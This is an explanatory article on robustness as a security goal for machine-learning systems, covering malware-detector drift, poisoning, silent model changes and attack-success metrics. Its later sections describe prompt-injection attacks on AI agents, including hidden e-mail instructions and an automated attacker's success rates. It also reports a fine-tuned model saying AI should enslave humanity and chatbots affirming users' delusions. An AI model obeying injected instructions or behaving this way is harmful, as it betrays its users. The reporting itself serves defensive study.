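# Robustness as a security objective for machine-learning systems that change

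## What does security ask of ordinary software, and what is different about a learned system?

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving as intended under a stated range of changes to its inputs, training data or surroundings, whether those changes are accidental or chosen by an attacker. Computer security developed around programs whose behaviour people wrote line by line, and its standard goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability. A machine-learning system instead takes much of its behaviour from data, and an attacker can sometimes make it fail without stealing, altering or blocking anything. Many researchers and official bodies therefore want learned systems to meet those three goals and also be robust.

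### The three classic objectives

A security objective is a property that a system must keep even when someone is trying to break it. Security objectives are usually grouped into three. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the official US wording, which comes from a 2002 federal law. An employer's payroll database, which holds names, salaries and bank account numbers, illustrates all three.

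Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the records. A clerk who copies the salary list for a newspaper breaks it. Integrity means nobody improperly changes or destroys the records. A thief who replaces an employee's account number with another breaks it. Availability means the people entitled to use the database can reach it when they need it. An attacker who floods the server with requests on payday breaks it. Some of these objectives can matter much more than others in the same system. In an example from the NIST standard, managers of a power plant find that disclosing their live sensor readings would do no harm, while false or missing readings could do severe harm.

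Attacks on payroll systems are common enough to have a name, "payroll pirate" attacks. Microsoft described one campaign in October 2025, in *Investigating targeted "payroll pirate" attacks affecting US universities*. The attackers e-mailed university staff about supposed illness on campus or misconduct by colleagues, and collected login details from those who followed the links. They opened the victims' profiles in Workday, a widely used personnel system, and redirected future salary payments to their own accounts. To hide the change, they set up mailbox rules that deleted Workday's warning messages. They also used 11 compromised accounts at three universities to send more of these e-mails to nearly 6,000 addresses at 25 universities.

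This was clearly a loss of integrity, although Microsoft found no flaw in Workday itself. The software accepted changes from anyone with a valid login, as its makers intended, but the person who used the login to make this change had no right to do so.

### Threat model, vulnerability, patch

Nobody can protect a system against everything, so security work starts from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The threat model for the payroll thieves might be that they want salary payments, know the staff's e-mail addresses and how the personnel system works, and can send convincing messages but cannot read or change the vendor's code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, classifies attackers by the same three properties. It distinguishes attackers' knowledge by separating white-box attackers,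 who know everything about the model, from black-box attackers, who can do little more than submit inputs and look at the answers.

A vulnerability is a gap in a system's defences that an attacker can use. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learning components, traces such gaps to mistakes in the code and flaws in the design, such as a default administrator password. Suppose the payroll system has a form for new bank details and passes whatever a user types straight to the database. A user can then run a database command by typing it instead of an account number. The developers fix this with a patch, a change to the program that closes the gap. In this case, the patch is a few lines that reject anything other than a valid account number. Once customers have installed it, the command no longer works, and a programmer can read the new lines to see why.

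Patching is one part of routine software security. The IRS Security Summit's *CSF Payroll Profile*, a checklist for payroll organisations, recommends checking that inputs are valid, installing patches automatically, keeping backups, giving each user only the access their job requires, and having a second person approve unusual events such as changes to direct deposits. Nearly all of these measures concern who may read, change or use data and systems.

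### How a model is made

Making a machine-learning model starts with examples. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of examples for malware detection, the task of telling harmful programs from harmless ones. It covers about 3.2 million files that appeared between September 2023 and December 2024, each labeled malicious or benign. For each file, a program computes up to 2,568 numbers that describe properties such as the file's size, text strings and digital signature.

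The next ingredient is a loss function, a formula that turns the model's errors on the examples into a single number. A common choice, which Li and Bertino (2025), in *LFreeDA*, use in training a detector for Windows malware, is

L = −Σᵢ Yᵢ · log Ŷᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the label of file i, written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other, and Ŷᵢ holds the probabilities that the model assigns to the two classes. Only the probability of the correct class therefore affects the loss. If the model gives a malicious file a 90% probability of being malicious, that file adds about 0.11 to the loss, compared with about 2.3 at a probability of 10%.

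Training searches for the settings, called parameters, that make the model's loss small. Joyce and colleagues used a standard method that builds decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the numbers describing a file. Their detector has 500 rounds of trees with 64 end points each, so up to 32,000 end points in total. Each end point holds a value that moves the verdict towards "malicious" or "benign". The training program, not the researchers, chose the questions and computed the values.

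A model can do well on its training examples by fitting their peculiarities, so developers test it on examples they have held back. Joyce and colleagues trained a malware detector on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the last 12. This imitates real use, where a detector always meets files newer than its training data. With the alarm threshold set so that 1% of benign files triggered a false alarm, the detector caught 94.48% of the malicious ones. The test set held 303,000 files of each kind, so these rates amount to about 16,700 missed malicious files and about 3,000 false alarms. This is a good result by the field's standards.

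After testing, the developers deploy the model, and it begins to classify files that nobody has labelled. Later they usually retrain it on newer examples and replace the old version. Some retrain at fixed intervals, while others wait for signs that the incoming data have changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares both approaches with never retraining.

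### Behaviour written down and behaviour implied by examples

A payroll program has a specification, a document that states what the program should do. If the specification requires one and a half times the hourly rate for every hour above 40, a programmer can find the matching line of code and compare the two. If the code does something else, it has a bug.

No such sentence exists for the malware detector. People can define malware well enough in words, as software that harms the user of the machine, but nobody can translate that definition into conditions on 2,568 numbers. Labels stand in for the definition, and they are only approximate. Joyce and colleagues used VirusTotal, a public service that runs uploaded files through about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it and benign if none did on a repeat scan at least 30 days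 after the file first appeared. They discarded the files in between. The detector's intended behaviour is thus to classify every file correctly, including files that do not exist yet, while its actual behaviour is whatever the fitted parameters produce.

*Security and Privacy* illustrates this with two boundaries, one between files that are malicious and files that are benign, and another between files the model classifies as malicious and the rest. The boundaries are close together where training examples are plentiful, but they never coincide everywhere, and an attacker can search for the places where they differ. Chen and Babar (2022), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, a survey of threats and development practices, cite earlier work that describes a transfer of control from source code to data.

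A learned system still includes a lot of ordinary software. The code that reads the files, runs the training and reports the verdicts can have vulnerabilities and need patches like any other code. The older security objectives also still apply, so the vendor has to keep the training data confidential, protect the parameters from tampering and keep the service running.

### A malware detector retrained every month

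A company that sells a malware detector might retrain it every month because malware keeps changing. Li and Bertino studied monthly retraining with malware collected between March and December 2024. Each month's malware included 81 to 126 families, or groups of related programs, and 27% to 50% of those families had not appeared the month before.

Suppose a criminal has written a program that steals passwords, and the detector flags it. The criminal changes parts of the file that aren't needed for the theft, perhaps by adding text that is common in harmless software or by compressing the code differently, and scans it again. After enough attempts, the detector labels the file benign, and the criminal sends it out. The vendor's code and the detector's trained parameters have not changed, and nobody has broken into the server. The criminal has only edited their own file and submitted it to a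 service meant to receive files, so by the definitions in the 2004 standard, nobody has disclosed, altered or blocked anything without permission.

Malware authors do work this way. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection with language models, cites research that found they often submit early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal, read the results and revise the malware until no product flags it. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal had missed at first and that enough products detected a month or more later. They selected these files by outcome, so some may have been missed because they were new rather than because anyone had tailored them to evade detection.

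Their own detector had trouble with the same files. The area under its precision-recall curve, a common score that equals 1 when a detector ranks every malicious file above every benign one, was 0.997 on the ordinary test files and 0.572 on the missed ones. Part of that drop occurred because half of the ordinary test files were malicious, against about 2% in the harder test, and the score falls when malicious files are rarer even if the detector is no worse. The chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen malicious file above a randomly chosen benign one does not depend on this mix. It was 99.7% on the ordinary files and 95.4% on the missed ones, so wrongly ordered pairs were about fifteen times as common. The detector was therefore weaker on the missed files, but by less than the first score suggests.

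### Robustness, evasion, poisoning and drift

The password thief exploited a lack of robustness. The edits did not stop the theft, so a robust detector would still have returned the correct verdict, "malicious". Robustness always refers to some range of changes. *Security and Privacy* gives the example of a violent-image detector whose verdict on a picture stays the same no matter how up to 5% of the pixels are changed. (Making such a range testable requires more formal measures.) Robustness to changes chosen by an attacker is called adversarial robustness. Vassilev and colleagues class a forced wrong verdict as a violation of integrity, so it is debatable whether robustness is a separate security objective.

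The thief used evasion, which means altering an input to a finished model so that the model errs. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The attacker starts from an input x and looks for a change δ such that the model's output, f(x + δ), is the answer the attacker wants. With malware, the altered file must also still run and do its harm, which rules out many changes that would work on a photograph. Evasion need not be sophisticated. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the investigators found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any mathematical search.

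Poisoning means altering the data or updates from which a system learns. The monthly retraining gives an attacker this second way in, because the vendor needs fresh files and some of them come from strangers. Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers can submit files to the platforms from which vendors collect samples, even when they can't control the labels. According to *Security and Privacy*, an antivirus company alleged in 2015 that a competitor had uploaded harmless files as viruses to the company's collection portal so that the company's product would raise false alarms. Successful poisoning leaves the parameters different from what they would have been, but the vendor's own training program sets them during a normal update.

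Drift is a change over time in the data a deployed system receives, or in the correct answers for that data. It can happen without an attacker, but in malware detection attackers cause much of it by writing new programs to evade current detectors. Its size varies between studies. Li and Bertino trained a model on malware from March to May 2024 and tested it, without updates, on the months from August to December. Its average accuracy was 7.6% to 12.6% below that of their best monthly updated version, which reached 82%. Joyce and colleagues saw little sign of decay on files up to 12 weeks newer than their training data, but their precision-recall score on families absent from that data was 0.899. They had trained on a full year of files, more than 2.6 million, while Li and Bertino had about 4,000 malware samples from their first three months. This difference in scale probably explains some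 of the gap. A detector trained on many versions of a malware family seems to cope with the next version but do worse on new families.

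## What changes in a learned system after it is built, and is ordinary software really more static?

A vendor that retrains its malware detector every month decides when the detector's parameters change. Other changes affect a learned system without any decision by its developer, and some make it less accurate even though its parameters stay the same. Ordinary software also changes, often more frequently than a model does. The main difference is that people find it much harder to tell what a change to a learned system has affected.

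### Drift

Drift changes the data around a model and leaves the model alone. Statisticians describe that data by how often each combination of input and correct answer occurs:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Here x is an input, such as a file, and y is the correct answer for it. P(x) changes when some kinds of file become more common, for example because a new malware family spreads. P(y | x) changes when the same features come to mean something else, for example because a compression tool that only honest developers used becomes popular with criminals. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists four patterns of drift: sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring. Recurring drift occurs in malware. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025), a study of Android malware datasets, cites industry partners who say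 they still see malware in circulation years after it first appeared.

Nobody controls drift as a whole, and it also occurs outside security. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) gives the examples of changing patient populations and viruses that adapt to their hosts. A model's operator can see new inputs but not their correct answers, so a loss of accuracy stays hidden until somebody labels fresh examples.

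Even existing labels can change. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (Paramitha, Feng and Massacci, 2025) studied models that search program code for vulnerabilities. People treat code as safe until someone finds a flaw in it, sometimes years later, so a dataset compiled today contains labels that nobody had when the code was written. The researchers rebuilt four datasets year by year, trained five models on the labels known at each date and tested them on the next year's labels. The models' performance went up and down with no significant trend, although it should have improved as data accumulated and labels settled.

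### How much accuracy drift costs

Malware detection offers the best measurements, because files carry dates and researchers can test detectors on them in chronological order. For a long time, many researchers instead shuffled files from all years before dividing them into training and test sets, so a detector could be trained on malware from 2016 and tested on malware from 2014.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured what this had hidden. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and scored detectors by

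F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of flagged apps that are malicious and R is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. Drebin, a well-known detector that looks at features such as the permissions an app requests, scored 0.91 on shuffled data. When the team trained it on 2014 and tested it on the following two years, it scored 0.58. MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call one another, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Shuffling inflates the score because it usually puts at least one member of every malware family into the training set.

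An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), covers 259,230 apps up to the end of 2018. Drebin again trained only on apps from 2014. Its score averaged 0.72 in 2015, 0.51 in 2016 and 0.39 in both 2017 and 2018, compared with 0.85 on shuffled data. A neural network with the same inputs did no better over the four years.

The longest record is *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), which covers just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. Haque, Hossain and colleagues trained four common types of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year to test the models on data with little drift. The best model scored 0.97 on those months, 0.59 on 2016–2017 and 0.47 on 2018–2025. In the two later periods it missed 51% and 64% of the malware, while its false-alarm rate stayed below 2%. Users get no sign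 of this kind of decay, because they see the false alarms but not the missed malware.

Part of the decline in F1 may reflect the mix of apps. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, which is far from the real ratio, but could not find enough malware for 2017 or for 2023 onwards. F1 tends to fall when malware is rarer, and two of the sharpest drops came in 2017 and 2024. But the share of malware missed, which does not depend on the mix, also rose steeply. The decline was uneven, with better scores in 2019–2022 than in 2018.

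The choice of dataset matters as much as the passage of time. Chow and colleagues compared two Android datasets that cover 2014 to 2018 and follow the TESSERACT rules. One detector, trained on each year and tested on the next, averaged 0.91 on one dataset and 0.72 on the other. The datasets differed in how their makers dated apps, where they found them and how many antivirus products had to flag an app before it counted as malware. Changing the source of the apps can reduce performance more than years of drift. When trained on Google Play apps, Drebin scored 0.78 on other Google Play apps and 0.27 on apps from other stores.

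Drift seems milder on Windows. In *AsmRAG* (2026), a detector from EMBER, an older collection of Windows malware data, scored 0.948 on files from mid-2023 and 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024. Kan and colleagues also found less drift in Windows and PDF malware than in Android malware, and suggest that this is because Windows develops more slowly. An Android detector that nobody updates can lose a third to a half of its score within a few years, while a Windows detector may lose only a few points in eighteen months. Scores fall over time in nearly all of these studies, but the rate measured for one detector can't be assumed for another.

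### Retraining and online learning

The usual remedy for drift is to change the model. According to *Trident*, the predominant method in malware detection is active learning, in which experts periodically label a selection of new files and the developer retrains the model with those files added to the training set. This works, but the experts' time makes it expensive. The developer decides when to retrain and on what data, and customers may see only a new version number or no sign of the change.

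Retraining can change every parameter even when the data stays the same, because training usually starts from random values. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe experiments in which researchers trained the same model several times from different starting values. They treat disagreements between the resulting models on stress tests as a warning sign about the whole training process. Two versions with the same average accuracy can therefore behave differently on unusual inputs, and an update can lose robustness that the old version had.

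Online learning removes the scheduled release. The system updates its model continuously from the data it receives in use, as a spam filter might after each message that a user marks as junk. The developer still controls the learning rule, but users supply the training data, and attackers can be among them. A monthly release gives testers an obvious time to evaluate the model, whereas a model that learns online may change while they are testing it.

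### Models that a supplier can change

Many companies use a language model on a supplier's computers rather than train their own. They send it requests through an API, an interface for other programs. The supplier can fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples), compress it by storing its parameters less precisely, or replace it, all without any change to the customer's own code.

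Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to notice. A language model writes text in small units called tokens, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Some suppliers report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded these values. The values wobble slightly even when nothing has changed, because of differences in hardware and in the other requests that the computer is handling, so the method compares averages from two sets of requests:

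S = (1/n) · Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

Here āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two sets, and n is the number of tokens seen. A large S means the service has probably changed.

They queried 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular supplier, every hour for more than four months in 2025, and compared each run of 24 readings with the next. They counted a change only if S was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Under this strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and which customers might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

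The method cannot tell a new model from new hardware or software running the old one, and one of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the service splits text into tokens. Silent change is common enough to matter, but most endpoints showed none, including all 19 from OpenAI.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) audited how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The researchers held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT-5 and counted harmful replies, such as treating a delusion as true, and helpful ones, such as pointing the user to support. When they tested the same API name again two months later, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. The name ends in "latest" and follows OpenAI's current chat product, so customers could expect updates, but they could not tell from the name when an update came or what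 it did.

Users' complaints are a poor substitute for such measurements. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which models wrote them. It used only pairs in which both models had fixed versions. Between May 2023 and August 2024, an average of 17.1% of votes called both answers bad, and for the same pair this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among voters who could be tracked over time, so a change in who was voting does not explain it. In 2024 the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. People had become harder to please, probably because they had got used to better models.

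### Changes around fixed parameters

A language model's answer depends on its parameters and its context, the text it receives with each request. The context usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that runs the service. Anyone who can edit the system prompt can change the behaviour of every copy at once. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

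Retrieved documents similarly affect an assistant's behaviour. An assistant for a company's staff might search a folder of policies and copy the relevant passages into the context. Anyone who edits a policy can then change the assistant's answers, even without knowing that it reads the folder. If the assistant searches the web, strangers gain much of this control. Some assistants also keep a memory, which stores notes from earlier sessions for use in later ones, so two people can get different behaviour from the same model on the same day. An operator can reconstruct what influenced an answer only by storing the full context of each request.

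The conversation itself is also part of the context. Kirgis and colleagues found that, in the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 and the older ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help about equally often over a whole conversation, but at different points. ChatGPT-4o did so most often around the fourth of 20 turns. It also referred users to help 40 times as often on the chat website as through the API, though OpenAI says both should give access to the same models. If the parameters were identical, as the researchers assumed but could not check, the difference came from instructions or filters around the model.

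A model's behavior can also depend on its harness, the program that passes it files and carries out its commands. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave coding agents instructions that contradicted their project's documentation. Some agents always complied without comment, others never did, and the same model could behave differently in different harnesses.

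### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs shape its later inputs. Attackers create one in malware detection when they revise flagged programs until they pass. The vendor retrains the detector on the revised versions, and the attackers start revising again. The vendor's analysts can create another loop, because they often choose which files to label by how unusual the files look compared with the training data. Malware that closely resembles harmless software may never reach an expert, in which case the next version of the detector will miss it again.

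With language models the loop can be shorter. Each reply becomes part of the context for the next one, so if a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief, the user may return with a stronger version of it, which the chatbot then answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) points to a slower loop, in which developers filter a model's outputs and use them as training data, so any flaw the filter misses can enter the parameters. Developers also train models on people's judgements of which answers are acceptable, and votes on Chatbot Arena suggest that better models make those judgements harsher.

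A developer can miss such a feedback loop even after seeing each of its steps, because different teams or companies are often responsible for them. The EU's AI Act imposes a specific duty regarding feedback loops in certain systems that continue to learn.

### Ordinary software changes too

Ordinary programs also change after they are built. Paramitha and colleagues did part of their work within AssureMOSS, a European project on the security of open-source software. Its organisers observe that companies assemble most software from parts that others wrote, and that security checks designed for large, slow updates now have to cope with small changes made within weeks by outside developers the company may not know about. The project therefore proposes to certify software continuously.

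A model can even change more slowly than the rest of a product. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues examined machine-learning systems with millions of users, and had full access to the systems' internals. Other code often depended on the exact pattern of a model's outputs. Where a product compared new results with stored ones, its developers had to keep the old model running until the new one had processed enough data. Security weaknesses in the models therefore often persisted for long periods. A company can also use a dated snapshot of a language model, which the supplier promises not to alter, while changing the prompts, filters and tools around it every week.

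Ordinary software can drift too. A payroll program with last year's tax rates gives wrong results even though nobody has edited it. But its developers know that the rates come from the law and can find the lines that contain them, whereas the developers of a learned malware detector have no outdated line to find.

The better-founded contrast is that a change to ordinary software leaves a readable record. When a programmer edits a payroll form, version-control software shows the old and new lines side by side. A colleague can read them, see which other parts of the program use that form and test those parts. The record gives reviewers a place to start, but such review often fails in practice. A small edit to a widely shared component can have effects that nobody foresaw. Evtimov and colleagues concede that conventional security research also deals with large code bases that are hard to interpret,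 and with bugs that appear only some of the time.

Retraining also has a record if the developer keeps the training data, settings and random starting values. The developer can use these to repeat the run, but not to work out which answers have changed. A comparison of the old and new parameters may contain billions of small differences, and no single one corresponds to a behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues fine-tuned five open models on ordinary chat conversations and found that even one training step on one conversation could detectably shift the probabilities of what follows the unrelated letter "x". Such a shift is usually harmless, and fine-tuning with a method that adjusts far fewer parameters was much harder to detect.

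Retraining can also have more serious side effects. Kaplan cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also led it to say, in answer to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity. The size of this effect varies widely. When another researcher fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code, 0.68% of their answers were misaligned in this sense, compared with 0.07% before. Retraining can therefore change any part of a model's behaviour, though not all of it changes, and developers have to run the new model to find out what did.

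### Why a security test result expires

When a learned system withstands testers' attacks, the result applies only to the parameters and configuration tested, and to the inputs and attacks of that period. Test results for ordinary programs also expire, for instance when someone discovers a new flaw in old code. But after a small patch, programmers can often argue that most of the earlier tests still apply because the patch does not change the code those tests covered. After retraining a learned system, developers have little basis for such an argument and need to repeat the tests.

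Changing a setting can be enough to change a model's behaviour. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%, but with reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share grew. Operators often turn reasoning down or off to save time and money, so a model could have passed a test in the default setting and then misbehaved in use. Both this model and a second one that Kaplan tested were small, and the harm was deliberate, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

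The test can change as well as the system. In *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026), researchers ran two versions of their test set-up on the same day under the same model name and got measurably different scores. With the newer set-up, a comparison went in opposite directions for Gemini 3.1 and Gemini 3.7. They recommend that every claim about a hosted model state the model's name, when it was in service, the test and the configuration.

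Repeating a test is useful only if testers know how much its result varies by chance. Kaplan first samples the same unchanged model twice, which should show no difference, and then calculates the smallest real change the test could detect. With a modest number of questions, the test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Some tests are cheap to repeat. Parikh runs fixed sets of questions on models from many developers for a few dollars or less per model, and designed them to be rerun at every release. Tests that rely on skilled human attackers cost far more to repeat, so their results are more likely to be out of date.

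## How is robustness stated as a goal that can be tested?

To test a claim that a system is robust, testers need to know which changes it should withstand, how far its performance may fall and how long the claim should hold. Ben Braiek and Khomh include the first two in their definition, under which a model is robust if changes from a specified domain do not push its performance below a permitted level. They add that a model that helps doctors make decisions should have far less room for error than a spam filter. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend a general level of acceptable risk, because that level depends so much on how a system is used. The time limit matters because test results become outdated as the system changes.

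For the malware detector, a testable claim might be that every monthly release this year will flag at least 80% of malicious files, even if criminals add as much as 10 kilobytes to each file and run 500 versions through the detector first. A tester can check this claim even if people disagree about what the numbers should be.

Without such details, the same model can look robust or fragile. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported February 2026 results for prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a language model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. When the model worked on code, all 200 attempts failed. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was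 78.6%.

### Standard risk and robust risk

The usual goal of machine learning is a low standard risk, which is the expected loss on unaltered inputs:

Standard risk = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

As before, x is an input, y is its correct answer, f(x) is the model's answer and ℓ is the loss. E is the expected value, which is the average over all the pairs (x, y) that the system will encounter, weighted by how often each occurs.

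Robust risk replaces the loss on each input with the largest loss that an attacker can cause by altering it:

Robust risk = E[ max { ℓ(f(x′), y) : x′ ∈ B(x) } ]

The perturbation set B(x) contains the altered versions of x that the attacker is allowed to use, and x′ is any one of them. An allowed alteration must leave the correct answer y unchanged, as the password thief's edits did. B(x) normally includes x itself, so robust risk is never lower than standard risk.

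Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, credits Madry and colleagues with turning this into a method of training, in which the developer looks for the parameters that make the maximum loss as small as possible. The same work set the standard test for small colour images, in which the attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255:

B(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every i }

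Here xᵢ is one colour value, rescaled to between 0 and 1. This set is precise and easy to compute with, but it leaves out much of what attackers do. Ben Braiek and Khomh point out that putting sunglasses on a face is a different kind of change from slightly distorting every pixel, and a model can resist one but not the other.

For malware, B(x) should contain every file that still runs and does the same harm as x. For a language model, it might contain any text an attacker can put on a web page. Nobody can describe such sets with a simple inequality, so testers often limit where attackers can place their text and how many attempts they get.

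### Poisoned training data and later releases

A poisoning attacker alters the training data instead of the input. If f(x; D) is the answer that a model trained on data D gives for x, the model is robust on x to k altered training points when

f(x; D′) = y for every D′ that differs from D in at most k examples

The number k is the attacker's budget, such as the number of files a criminal can get into the vendor's next training set. This definition lets the attacker choose a different D′ for each input, so it fits a criminal who wants one particular program to pass. An attacker who wants to ruin the detector in general must use a single poisoned dataset for every input, so robustness against that attacker is easier to achieve.

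Testing this directly is usually impossible, because each D′ needs its own training run. With the 2.6 million training files that Joyce and colleagues used, checking the effect of removing each possible pair would take about 3.4 trillion runs.

Over time, the goal becomes a floor under robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model gets right under every allowed alteration:

RAₜ ≥ a for every release t = 1, …, T

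RAₜ is the robust accuracy of release t on the data of its time, a is the floor and T is the number of releases the claim covers. An average would be a weaker goal. If eleven monthly releases score 70% and one scores 40%, the average is 67.5%, but attackers have a month in which the detector is much easier to fool. A floor still allows some inputs to lose robustness as long as others gain it, so it can't replace an input-by-input comparison of old and new versions. A model that learns online has no releases, so its operator has to test it at fixed intervals.

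### What a robustness test measures

Suppose a tester has 1,000 inputs. The model gets 950 right when they are unaltered, and 600 right under every alteration the tester tries. Its standard accuracy is 95% and its measured robust accuracy is 60%. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its standard risk is 5% and its measured robust risk is 40%. Both risks include the 50 inputs that the model gets wrong when they are unaltered.

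Requiring a model to withstand every alteration is much stricter than averaging its accuracy across them. Suppose the tester used five alterations, and each fooled the model on a different 70 inputs. The model's accuracy would be 88% under each alteration, and therefore 88% on average, yet at least one alteration would have fooled it on 350 of the 950 inputs. An average is reasonable for accidental changes such as snow on a traffic sign, but an attacker looks for the model's weakest point. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness when leading image models faced several types of alteration. In an earlier study that Talluri reviews, Dai and colleagues tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths, and the models' worst-case accuracy was below that of random guessing.

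The measured 60% is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy for those 1,000 inputs. Finding one altered input that fools the model proves that the model is not robust there, but a search can miss such an input even when it exists. The standard image test often uses pictures with 3,072 colour values, each of which the attacker can set to as many as 17 levels, so one picture has up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ allowed versions. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of them, and a better search can only lower the score. Applying a result from 1,000 inputs to all the inputs the model will receive also adds a sampling error of about three percentage points either way.

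Better searches for successful attacks have often lowered measured robust accuracy. Talluri reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 image models with defences against attack and found lower robust accuracy than before in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. For some models and perturbation sets, a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy, although researchers have found bugs in three established programs that check such proofs.

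A test that Anthropic published in September 2026 shows how much a stronger attacker can change a result. It used 40 coding scenarios and an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, which had 200 attempts at each. Against Claude Opus 5, 2.68% of attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93% of its attempts succeeded on the same scenarios. Anthropic considers this a highly permissive threat model, because Gray Swan had optimised the attacker on the test scenarios. A safety filter also passed some requests to an older model instead of Opus 5. The 90.93% is therefore a poor forecast of what real criminals would achieve, but it shows that an attacker could succeed more often than the 2.68% measured at first.

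### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker achieves their goal. The two rates can differ widely. In Anthropic's test with the weaker attacker, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios (67.5%). The per-attempt rate helps estimate how many attacks will get through in a large volume of traffic, while the per-scenario rate matters more when an attacker can keep trying.

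Recent work on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, measures robustness in several ways. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a large public competition, divides the number of successful attacks by the number of conversations participants had with a model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the share of test cases in which the attack works, and adds Success@N, the share in which at least one of N separate attempts works. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses the reverse, ARR@k, which is the share of scenarios in which the first k adaptive attempts all fail, in effect robust accuracy against an attacker with k tries.

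Results also depend on what the attacker has to achieve. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a collection of prompt-injection tests for agents that use web browsers, separates attacks that only affect the agent's answer from attacks that make it change something in an application. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the first kind succeeded in 40.57% of tasks and the second in 7.90%. A combined rate would depend on how many tasks of each kind the test included.

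### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. A defence that stops 99% of attacks can therefore offer little protection against an attacker who can try 500 times.

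The attempts can have different targets. In an example from Anthropic, an attacker sends a single e-mail with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes, where AI agents will summarise it. At a success rate of 1%, about ten of those agents would obey on average, even if the attempts are not independent.

The formula does, however, assume that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. This assumption often fails because some cases are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate is again 1%, but after 100 attempts per scenario the attacker has almost certainly broken only the weak one, which is 10% of scenarios rather than the 63% given by the formula.

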